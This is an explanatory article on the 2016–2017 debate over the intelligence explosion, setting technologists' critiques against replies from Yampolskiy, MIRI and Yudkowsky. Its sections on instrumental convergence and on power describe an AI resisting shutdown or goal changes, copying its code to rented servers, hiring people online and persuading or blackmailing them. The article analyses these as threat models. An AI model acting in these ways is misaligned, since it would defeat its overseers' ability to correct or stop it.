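# Technologist critiques of the intelligence explosion in 2016–2017 and the replies they drew

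## What is an intelligence explosion, and who was arguing about it in 2016 and 2017?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs a better one, and the cycle repeats until machines are far more intelligent than humans. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. In 2016 and 2017, several people who built or wrote about technology attacked it in widely read essays and talks. Some thought it would not happen, and others thought that clever people were prone to believing in it for bad reasons. Researchers who took the idea seriously replied, often point by point.

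Three related terms recur in the dispute. Superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements make it better at improving itself further. The technological singularity is the point at which this runaway improvement starts. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) defines the singularity strictly, as a machine becoming able to redesign itself and its intelligence then growing exponentially until it exceeds ours "by orders of magnitude". A person can reject the singularity in this sense and still expect machines smarter than people, as Walsh did.

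### Good's passage of 1965

Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. According to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and Good had a first version of his own argument by 1959. Good developed it in talks in 1962 and 1963 and published it in 1965 in the series *Advances in Computers*.

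In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

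The first step in Good's argument follows from his definition, because a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual task also surpasses its own engineers at engineering. His claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is weaker. Even if a machine can design a better machine, the improvement might be small, and the next one might be harder to make. Much of the debate fifty years later was about whether such improvements would add up to an explosion.

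Good opened the paper with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", so he was hardly raising an alarm. But he attached a condition to the line about the last invention, which was that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the passage tend to trim it. Walsh stops just before the condition, and so does the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which exists largely because of concern about controlling such machines. Good had already touched on machine motives in 1962, when he noted that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement and proposed letting it improve itself instead.

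The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later put the singularity at around 2045.

### Bostrom's version

The critics of 2016 and 2017 were mostly answering a newer and much longer statement of the case, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that machine intelligence might pass quite quickly from the human level to far beyond it, and that this could be catastrophic for humanity unless people had worked out beforehand how to control it.

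In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group on his book. Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. At some point, which Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it. From then on, making the system smarter increases the effort going into improving it, which makes it smarter still.

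If the effort in the fraction is proportional to intelligence, I, after the crossover, then growth depends on how recalcitrance changes. If recalcitrance stays constant, dI/dt is proportional to I, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows linearly. If it rises faster than I, progress slows down even though the machine is doing all the work. A feedback loop alone therefore does not produce an explosion. Bostrom's argument also depended on recalcitrance staying fairly low, which he thought it would, partly because a project could buy more hardware and partly because a machine could read what humanity had already written.

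The crossover may also be a long way off. The summary in *Superintelligence 6* uses Google as an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its own staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05 percent of its labor, so its next improvement arrives sooner by about that much. This feedback loop has almost no effect, and it would start to matter only if Google's products did a large share of Google's work. The summary's writer set out Bostrom's case for a rapid transition in ten steps and then said that it did not seem to hold, so some people who took the subject seriously also had doubts about speed.

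### The argument in six premises

One of the clearest short statements of Bostrom's argument came from a man who wanted to demolish it. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who ran the bookmarking site Pinboard, gave a talk at a conference in Zagreb in October 2016 and put the text, *Superintelligence* (2016), on his site Idle Words. The talk borrows the title of Bostrom's book and adds a subtitle, "The Idea That Eats Smart People". Before attacking the argument he listed what a person has to believe for it to go through:

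1. Thinking minds exist. Human brains show that matter can think.
2. Brains run on ordinary physics. With enough knowledge, engineers could copy a brain's structure and reproduce its behavior in electronics.
3. Many other kinds of mind are possible, some of them much smarter than ours. Evolution produced the cheetah and could never have produced the motorcycle directly, but motorcycles are possible all the same. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and nobody knows which.
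4. Hardware has room to improve. Computers can get smaller and faster by several more orders of magnitude before they reach a physical limit.
5. An artificial mind would work at machine speed, in microseconds where brains take hours. It could redesign itself and move into the new design without going through school again.
6. Whatever its goals, the machine will want to improve itself, because a smarter machine is better at reaching them.

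Anyone who accepts all six premises is led to an intelligence explosion. Once the machine matches its designers, it no longer needs them. It works much faster than they did and stops improving only at some natural limit, which may be far above the human level. Cegłowski illustrated this with a robot built to tell jokes. Its makers improve it day by day until it is funnier than any human. While they are home for the weekend, it improves its own ability to rewrite itself. On Monday it greets them with a joke and they die laughing, and then so does the rest of humanity. He called the story a caricature and said he was telling it to vaccinate his audience.

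The argument for a sudden intelligence explosion depends mainly on the premises about speed and self-improvement. A physicalist who thinks that evolution left room for minds smarter than ours will readily grant the first four premises, but those establish only that something far smarter than a person could exist.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published the following January, credited him with "a good job of laying out Bostrom's full argument" but corrected the last premise. Bostrom had claimed that self-improvement, where feasible, is a useful step toward many goals, not that every general intelligence will want to improve itself. The corrected premise is easier to defend, because a single lazy genius would disprove a claim about all minds but not a claim about what is useful for many goals.

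### Goals and speed

The six premises don't imply that the machine would be dangerous, since a vastly intelligent system might be kind or might do as people ask. The argument that it would be dangerous depends on two further claims about goals, which Bostrom had set out two years before the book.

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) stated it in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which an agent can use to pursue any goal. His examples were a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay and one whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely they are. It implies that a machine need not grow benevolent as it grows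 more intelligent, but Bostrom pointed out that it does not imply that builders can easily give a machine the goal they choose.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals are likely to share some intermediate aims, because those aims help achieve almost any goal. A machine built to count sand has a reason to keep operating, even if it places no value on its own survival, because it cannot count sand once it no longer exists. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, since it would count less sand if its goal changed. Gaining resources would help it too. Bostrom avoided calling these aims "drives" because people can do something as a means to an end without having a drive to do it, as most do when they file a tax return. Together, the two theses imply that a machine with a harmless-sounding purpose may still resist being switched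 off.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom called it fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. A coarser division is enough for most of the arguments of 2016 and 2017, with fast meaning days to months and slow meaning years or decades. The speed matters because it determines how much time people have to notice and correct a mistake in the machine's goals, which was only a weekend in the example of the joke-telling robot.

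### Why the argument broke out when it did

Bostrom's book reached influential people. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Like Good, he argued that such a machine would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Walsh lists Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak among those who gave similar warnings. By 2017, the question the writer Kevin Kelly got most often after his talks on AI was whether computers would become so much smarter than people that humans would go extinct.

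AI was also visibly improving. Neural networks with many layers had recently brought large gains in speech recognition and computer vision, and investors were putting millions and sometimes billions of dollars into the field. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Defenders of the intelligence explosion soon cited Go programs in their replies as examples of how fast a machine can gather experience.

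Many AI researchers had not discussed the subject until then. Walsh observed that people had debated the singularity more outside the mainstream AI community than within it, and he thought its association with life extension and transhumanism had distracted people from a serious question. Eden (2016) concluded in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, a January report for policy makers, that the debate had "barely begun".

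### The critics and the people who answered them

Two of the critics, Toby Walsh and Andrew Ng, were prominent AI researchers. Ng made his objection in talks and interviews rather than in a definitive essay, usually by comparing fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. François Chollet was the engineer behind Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. Cegłowski and Kelly approached the question as observers of the technology industry. Kelly had already addressed it in a November 2014 comment on the website Edge, "Why I don't fear super intelligence", which is listed in the bibliography of *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021).

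Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied to Walsh's paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied to Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published on the institute's site. Chollet's essay argued against the idea of a "seed AI", a term Yudkowsky coined in 1998 for a first system able to start recursive self-improvement.

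| Date | Author | Who the author was | Text and where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| From January 2015, again in 2016 and 2017 | Andrew Ng | Stanford computer scientist; chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu until 2017 | Remarks in talks and interviews |
| February 2016 | Walsh | Professor of AI at the University of New South Wales | *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, a workshop paper at the AAAI conference in Phoenix, Arizona |
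| 29 October 2016 | Maciej Cegłowski | Web developer and essayist | *Superintelligence*, a talk at Web Camp Zagreb, with the text on Idle Words |
| 13 January 2017 | MIRI | Research institute working on the safety of advanced AI | *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, on the institute's site |
| 25 April 2017 | Kelly | Technology writer, founding executive editor of *Wired*, author of *The Inevitable* | Essay in the online magazine *Backchannel*, calling superhuman AI a myth |
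| 31 May 2017 | Roman Yampolskiy | Computer scientist at the University of Louisville | *The Singularity May Be Near*, a paper posted online in reply to Walsh |
| November 2017 | François Chollet | Creator of Keras, engineer at Google | *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, an essay on the blogging site Medium |
| 6 December 2017 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder of MIRI | Reply to Chollet, on the site of MIRI |

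The two sides were sometimes closer than their papers' titles suggest. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) matched each of Walsh's six arguments with a passage from his own paper, posted a year before Walsh's, and found the two lists almost identical. Unlike Walsh, he judged a singularity more likely than not. He thanked Walsh for encouraging the reply. Chollet, by contrast, complained on Twitter that the only opposition to his essay consisted of "braindead arguments and insults". Yudkowsky quoted the complaint at the top of his reply and wrote that, if this was true, Chollet deserved a better response.

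## Could machines become smarter than people without running away?

Toby Walsh expected machines to become smarter than people but denied that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. In his 2016 paper, he predicted machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years and said many of his colleagues in AI expected the same. His earliest date, 2046, is one year after the date Kurzweil gave for the singularity.

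Walsh gave six arguments for calling a runaway "improbable", and Yampolskiy answered all six. Such arguments might show that a runaway is impossible, that it is unlikely, or only that it is not guaranteed. Showing that it is not guaranteed is enough to refute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Walsh's conclusion requires showing that it is unlikely.

### Two mathematical quibbles

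Walsh's first quibble was that many proponents of a "singularity" argue only for exponential growth, which has no singularity in the mathematical sense. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a finite value. The function 1/(1−t) equals 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and it has a singularity at t = 1, where it has no value. The exponential function 2^t reaches 1,024 at t = 10 and keeps doubling, but it is finite at every t.

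Bostrom's feedback loop gives exponential growth if recalcitrance stays constant, but a stronger loop can give growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. For example, if intelligence I starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to I², then I = 1/(1−t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Some proponents argued for something like this. In *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis that Walsh singled out for criticism, Chalmers (2010) quotes a version Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and machines as able as people take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, and Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete.

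Kurzweil (2006) had already answered a similar complaint from Kevin Kelly in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. He wrote that the singularity metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, past which an outsider can hardly see, and not to a point of infinity. The objection to the word therefore doesn't affect the prediction.

Walsh's second quibble was that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line if one measures it on a logarithmic scale, since the base-2 logarithm of 2^t is t. Chalmers had already conceded this, and answered that the measure has to fit our intuitive sense of intelligence well enough for "far more intelligent" to mean something. Measuring earthquakes on a logarithmic scale doesn't reduce the damage they do. The quibble also applies to Walsh's own argument, because whether intelligence fails to grow exponentially depends on the scale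 just as much. He dealt with this by assuming an "appropriate and reasonable" scale.

Walsh's definition is narrower than it needs to be. Chalmers, replying later to commentaries on his paper, defined an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a smarter one. That definition does not require exponential growth, so a rise that started fast and then flattened out far above human level would satisfy it even if Walsh is right.

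### The fast-thinking dog

Electronics is much faster than brain tissue, and proponents often give this as a reason to expect a runaway. Walsh replied that speed alone adds no intelligence. Adapting an example from Vinge, he wrote that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. People also need years of experience and training to become intelligent, and he doubted that a higher clock speed could replace them.

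Yampolskiy disputed the dog argument. He pointed out that nobody has done the experiment and that trainers have taught animals some sign language and basic math. Given thousands of years, he argued, a dog might learn to play "a decent game of chess". To the objection that dogs lack the necessary brain structures, he replied that some people have near-normal abilities despite missing most of their brains. He added that an Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow for live speech recognition but could do it if it ran faster.

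The processor example is a weak reply because it works only if someone already has a program that recognizes speech, which speed then makes usable. A better reply is that dogs can't play chess at any speed, but the machine in Walsh's own forecast is already smarter than the people who do AI research. Running it a thousand times faster would yield roughly a thousand years of thinking per year, although its experiments might not speed up as much. Chalmers did not count speed as intelligence, but he still expected a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, to produce some of the effects of an explosion.

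Walsh's argument therefore refutes the idea that faster chips alone could produce superintelligence. Yampolskiy himself had similarly argued in 2015 that a system that buys more memory is not improving itself recursively, because it gets no better at making improvements. For the improvement to be recursive, the system would have to invent a better kind of memory.

### Is the human level a threshold?

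In most accounts of the singularity, the runaway begins when machines reach human intelligence. Walsh called this anthropocentric. Human intelligence covers a range on a spectrum that runs from the cockroach through the mouse to us, and he asked whether a machine has to pass the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin had each shown that we are less special than we thought, and he expected AI to do the same.

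Yampolskiy answered that some experts single out the human level because of the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis holds that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly those functions on the whole numbers that a Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer, can compute. So a human being is, in principle, equivalent to a universal computer.

Computational universality doesn't help much here, because an ordinary laptop is also a universal computer, apart from its finite memory, and no laptop has run away. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a long essay on the website Gwern, explains why we can learn so little about real minds from this kind of equivalence. An ant could perhaps understand human civilization if it had billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks, but no real ant has that much time or memory.

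Good's original argument gives the human level a role without treating human intelligence as special. People are the ones improving AI at present, so the important threshold is where a machine becomes better at that job than they are. Walsh anticipated this argument and said that it "supposes its conclusion", because it assumes people are clever enough to build a machine that can start the process. But he had already predicted that people would build a superhuman machine, which grants much of the assumption. It is still unclear whether that machine would be clever enough to continue the process. Yampolskiy also doubted this in an earlier paper, noting that humans have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, but have not worked out how it produces their intelligence. Nobody knows how much more intelligent than humans a system must be to understand itself.

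Walsh allowed that some level of intelligence might be a tipping point, even if the human level is not. His argument removes a reason to expect a runaway when machines reach human-level intelligence, but it does not make a runaway improbable.

### From AI to AI+

Walsh thought his "meta-intelligence" argument was one of the strongest. He wrote that believers in a singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at it, and he took his example of this confusion from Chalmers.

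Chalmers had divided the path to superintelligence into three steps. First, people build AI, which he defined as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, follows soon afterwards. AI++ follows soon after that, and is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He conservatively took "soon" to mean within decades.

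The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software isn't obviously extendible either, since past a certain point a better copy is only more faithful. He thought machine learning was extendible, because if it produces an AI, then before long "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process".

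Walsh asked why anyone should expect that. He argued that progress in learning algorithms had been slow and difficult, and that an algorithm often stops improving at a task whatever its makers try. Recent gains from deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, had come largely from bigger networks and more data. A network that gets better at recognizing speech does not become a better learning algorithm. He argued that people also find it much easier to learn a task than to learn how to learn, and that IQ scores have risen only slowly over a century. In 2016 he also claimed that we use only a fraction of our brains' capabilities, but he left this out of the magazine version.

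This evidence weakens the step from AI to AI+ less than Walsh supposed. The "we" in Chalmers's sentence refers to human engineers, so the machine does not have to improve itself. Engineers can also extend the learning process by training bigger networks on more data. Walsh himself forecast that AI+ would arrive.

The machine takes over the design work only in the step from AI+ to AI++. For this step, Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If this holds at every generation, AI++ follows by induction. Walsh's distinction is best read as an objection to this thesis, since a system could be smarter than its maker but no better at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers agreed that the thesis was perhaps the most promising part of the argument to challenge.

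Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence is by definition better than people in every domain, including AI research. This rules out the speech recognizer as a counterexample, because it can't do AI research at all. But it doesn't show that there are further improvements for even the best researcher to find. Yampolskiy recognized this, and he called meta-intelligence "probably the strongest of all presented objections to intelligence explosion".

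The science fiction writer Ted Chiang later sharpened the argument in a passage quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch*. He pointed out that some people have IQs of 160, but none has raised anyone else's from 70 to 100. The obvious reply is that they had no way to edit a brain.

### Brain surgery and retraining

Cegłowski had the same idea as Walsh. In his talk on Idle Words, he observed that he could not find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he became the world's greatest neurosurgeon. Brains are too interconnected for that, and artificial minds may be too. He argued that a sudden takeoff requires some feature that the system can repeatedly optimize to get better at improving itself.

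MIRI replied that the ability to improve oneself is one obvious way in which machines might differ from people. Someone who discovers a better design for a neuron can't install it in their own head. An AI system that finds a faster way to do a neural network's arithmetic, such as shifting binary digits instead of multiplying, can patch itself, restart and work faster. It can also copy its code to build a "child". An improvement to its basic learning algorithm would help it in every new subject. MIRI thought that using chips to design better chips was already a much more impressive loop than using people to make better people.

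This shows that a machine could access its own workings, but Cegłowski had asked for more than access. Replacing multiplications with shifts works only once, and MIRI gave no reason to think the next improvement would be as easy to find.

Cegłowski's second argument was about the AI that existed in 2016. Its successes came from training fairly simple neural networks on enormous amounts of data. The trained networks were opaque, and he saw nothing in them to tweak "short of retraining on even more data". MIRI answered "that may be true", added in parentheses that it also might not be, and said the problem was worth working on early whether or not such machines were close. This reply changes the subject from whether AI can improve itself to when people should start worrying.

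The numbers inside a trained network are hard to interpret, but the program that trains it is ordinary code, which people wrote and keep rewriting. A capable enough system could rewrite that code too, as AI systems have since begun to do, and then train a successor. Retraining would take time and money in every generation. That is a good objection to Cegłowski's caricature of a robot that transforms itself over a weekend, but it doesn't rule out a slower process.

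### Diminishing returns

Walsh said that AI research had usually made easy gains at first and then run into great difficulty, whereas proponents of the intelligence explosion tend to assume that each generation of machines will be better than the last by a constant fraction. If the gains shrink with each generation instead, a machine could keep improving itself forever and still gain very little overall.

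In his example, intelligence starts at 1, the first improvement adds 1/2, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total rises to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. After n improvements it is 2 − 1/2^n, which gets ever closer to 2 but never reaches it. Chalmers had considered a similar case, in which a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Compounded, those gains level off about 21 percent above the starting point.

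Yampolskiy objected that many series with shrinking terms have no ceiling. His example was the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which eventually passes any number. He is right about the mathematics, but the numbers are not encouraging for him:

| Improvements made | Each gain half the last (Walsh) | Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 ... (Yampolskiy) | Each generation 10 percent better |
|---|---|---|---|
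| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 100 | just under 2 | 5.2 | about 13,800 |
| 1,000 | just under 2 | 7.5 | about 10^41 |

A machine on the harmonic path needs more than twelve thousand improvements to become ten times as intelligent. That would not be an explosion unless the improvements also came faster and faster. So Yampolskiy showed that diminishing returns need not mean a ceiling, but he did not show that they allow a runaway.

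Walsh's choice to make each gain half the previous one matters more than the fact that his series converges. If the first gain is still 1/2 but each later gain is nine tenths of the one before, the total approaches 6 times the intelligence of the first version. If each is 99 hundredths of the one before, it approaches 51 times. Walsh would still be right that growth is not unending, but a machine 51 times as intelligent as its first version might be far more intelligent than people. He chose one half as an illustration and did not claim to have measured it.

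Yampolskiy also suggested that an improving system might make more important discoveries as it went along, and concluded that undiminished returns were "just as possible" as diminishing ones. He had no measurements to support this either. Chalmers, who thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, did offer a comparison between Turing and an average human. The difference in their design ability is small on any absolute scale, but Turing gave us the computer. This is suggestive, but the computers of Turing's day were not more intelligent than Turing, and an intelligence explosion requires each generation to design a successor more intelligent than itself.

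Walsh's other reason for expecting diminishing returns was that the subject might get harder. He took this from *The Singularity Isn't Near*, by Paul Allen and Mark Greaves (2011). Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, used the term "complexity brake" for the way progress slows as scientists go deeper into a natural system and need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, he and Greaves argued that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045, largely because scientists understood the brain so poorly. They allowed that a singularity might happen one day. Walsh instead used the complexity brake to argue that progress might slow after machines reached human level.

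Machines may well become smarter than people without running away. What Bostrom calls rising recalcitrance would slow their improvement, by an amount that depends on the returns to research, meaning how much capability each doubling of research effort adds. In 2016 and 2017 neither side had a figure for these returns. Diminishing returns are a real reason to doubt a runaway, and of Walsh's arguments, this one comes closest to showing that a runaway is "improbable".

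### How high is the ceiling?

Walsh's fifth argument was that the universe has limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and no machine can know both a particle's position and its momentum exactly. Complex systems also seem to have limits, and he gave the example of Dunbar's number, which limits human groups to between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit. Walsh saw no reason to think that people are either near that limit or far below it.

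Kelly (2017) thought the fear of superhuman AI required five assumptions, including that "Intelligence can be expanded without limit". He granted that the assumptions might turn out to be true but found no evidence for them so far. In the copy of the essay on his site, The Technium, he countered that "dimensions of intelligence are not infinite".

He is surely right about that, but proponents don't need infinity. They need room above the human level. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that neither Good nor Vinge required intelligence to grow forever, and compares the singularity to a runaway train, which never approaches the speed of light and has still escaped its driver. Yampolskiy made the same basic reply to Walsh: limits exist, but they may be so distant that they make no practical difference. (He went on to speculate that the constants of physics might change faster than a machine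 improves, which adds nothing.)

How long a runaway could last depends on how much smarter than people a mind can be. Cegłowski offered two guesses at the limit, twice as smart as a person and sixty thousand times as smart. Exponential growth from the human level would end after one doubling in the first case and about sixteen in the second.

There are some reasons to expect the ceiling on intelligence to be high. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper bound. Human skulls have to fit through birth canals and human brains run on about 20 watts, but data centers don't have these limits. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, argues more generally that the constraints on evolved brains need not bind artificial ones. Even Dunbar's number supports this view, because it comes from a correlation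 across primates in which species with bigger brains live in bigger groups, so it applies to brains of our size. None of this shows where the ceiling is, but Walsh's argument needs it to be low, and he gave no evidence that it is.

### Problems that stay hard

Some problems are undecidable, which means no program can solve every case, however much computing power it has. Many others can be solved in principle but become infeasible as they get larger, and Walsh's last argument was that even exponential improvement in machines would not be enough to solve them.

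The standard example is the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. There are 181,440 possible tours of 10 cities and about 6 × 10^16 of 20. If a computer can check every tour for at most 20 cities, one a million times faster can do so for at most 24 in the same time.

Yampolskiy replied that superintelligence doesn't require solving undecidable problems, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He also hoped that quantum computers, or machines not yet discovered, would get round the rest. The first reply is sound, but the second is weak because no one has shown that a quantum computer could solve the hardest of these problems efficiently, and the other machines are hypothetical.

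*Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the fullest answer: results about hard problems usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, which people rarely need. Programmers have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 cities, which would be infeasible by checking every route. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route within 0.05 percent of the best possible. Go is very hard in the technical sense, yet machines beat the best humans at it. Both players face the same difficulty, so the one with better shortcuts wins. Walsh knew that much of AI consists of such shortcuts and argued instead that for some problems even the shortcuts must be bad, but that limit applies to people too.

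The same essay responds to a version of the argument by the writer Ramez Naam, in which designing a mind of intelligence N takes effort proportional to N². An AI of intelligence 2 could then design one of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Naam concluded that there would be no "escape velocity". But the AI could match itself with almost no effort by copying its own code, so the model must be wrong somewhere. Naam also held computing resources fixed, whereas a machine might acquire more. If difficulty does rise steeply, returns again diminish, but we can't use complexity theory to determine how steeply it rises for building a better AI.

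### Do six doubts add up to "improbable"?

None of Walsh's arguments alone makes a runaway impossible, and he did not say that any of them did. His case for "improbable" has to rest on all of them together. That is a reasonable way to argue, because if six independent obstacles each had a one in five chance of stopping the process, it would get past all of them only about 26 percent of the time.

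Walsh's six arguments overlap, however. Walsh himself noted that computational complexity may be one of the limits on intelligence he had already counted. The arguments from meta-intelligence and diminishing returns both depend on whether a smarter machine can keep finding improvements of a useful size. The dog argument and the charge of anthropocentrism answer particular arguments for a runaway, so they don't weaken a case that rests on other grounds. That leaves roughly two uncertain quantities, the size of successive improvements and the height of the limits on intelligence, and Walsh didn't estimate either.

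Yampolskiy set the obstacles against a list of advantages that a machine would have over human researchers, including that it never sleeps, can read and edit its own code, and can be copied by anyone. These are good reasons to expect AI research to speed up once machines do it, but they don't settle how far it would go.

If Walsh was right, people will still end up with machines more intelligent than themselves, but perhaps only at the speed of human engineering, since we "might just have to program much of this painfully ourselves". In that case, he expected the effects on the economy and society to be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists had predicted. He still expected large effects on work and war, and wanted planning for both to start at once.

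## Would a smarter machine want power over people, and could it get it?

Cegłowski thought that even if people built machines far more intelligent than themselves, whether over a weekend or over several decades, the machines might be harmless. They might be unable to make people obey them, or they might not want anything that threatened people. Either objection would be enough, because a machine is a danger in Bostrom's sense only if it can take power from people and has some reason to.

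### Cats and emus

In his talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski imagined Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a cat carrier. Hawking can study feline behavior all he likes, but he can't talk an unwilling cat into the carrier. Cegłowski denied that he was cheating by choosing a disabled man, since a new AI would also lack a usable body. It would sit on a server and have to talk to people to get anything done. He doubted that it would be good at this, because a mind much smarter than ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

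Having a body might not help much either. Einstein, who was burly according to Cegłowski, could try to grab his cat, but his intelligence would be no use and the cat might fend him off. Even groups of people with modern weapons can fail against animals. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers set out to kill emus on behalf of struggling farmers, using trucks with mounted machine guns, but the birds scattered and, in Cegłowski's account, defeated them.

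Matthew Gray, who wrote the reply for MIRI, thought an internet connection could substitute for a body. With one, a program can trade stocks, open an email account, hire freelancers, phone people in a synthetic voice, rent computers and copy its own code onto them. To get a cat into a carrier, it could pay someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. These examples refute the claim that a machine on a server can't act in the world, but they don't show how far it would get before someone noticed.

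Gray also pointed out that people, unlike cats, act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so someone who can only send them text can still persuade, hire or blackmail them. I think this defeats the analogy, because Hawking couldn't have lifted the cat himself but could have asked an assistant to do it.

Gray didn't directly answer Cegłowski's doubt about whether a very alien mind would understand us. Cegłowski wasn't consistent about it, since later in the same talk he imagined an idle AI using its "hyperpersuasion" to get people to bring it brownies.

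On the emus, Gray replied that repeated contests favor the side that learns. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Researchers have developed a gene that makes male mosquitoes father only sons. The sons inherit the gene and do the same, until there are too few females to sustain the population.

Losing one battle is weak evidence about the hundredth, but Gray's rule only helps a machine that gets to fight a hundred. People could switch off a machine whose first attempt failed, unless it had already copied itself elsewhere, whereas rats could never do that to people after the first trap failed. People would also learn from the machine's attempt. There are still plenty of rats, though few people would be reassured to hear that humanity might survive in the same way. Gray thought we could probably engineer a disease to kill all rats if we didn't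 mind the side effects, but this is a guess.

### Does a high IQ bring power?

In passages Yudkowsky quotes in his reply on MIRI's site, Chollet argued that if brains mattered most, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and take over the world. They don't, so he expected that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in our world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

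The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered the claim about people by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Another computer scientist, Boaz Barak (2017), agreed with Chollet in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* that people who changed the course of history had usually needed more than intelligence. His example was William James Sidis, a child prodigy who ended up in obscurity. Aaronson and Barak can both be right, because great intelligence has often led to great discoveries but much less often to power over other people. Newton and Einstein, for example, solved famous problems but did not come near taking over the world.

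Yudkowsky's main objection was to the step from people to machines. He argued that humans vary very little. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would inherit all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favor the separate parts. Any complex mental machinery must therefore be present in nearly everyone. Einstein had roughly the same mental machinery as his neighbors, not a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster, so we can't learn from him what such a brain would do. Similarly, height may be a poor predictor of which professional basketball player will score most, because nearly all of them are tall, but height still matters in basketball.

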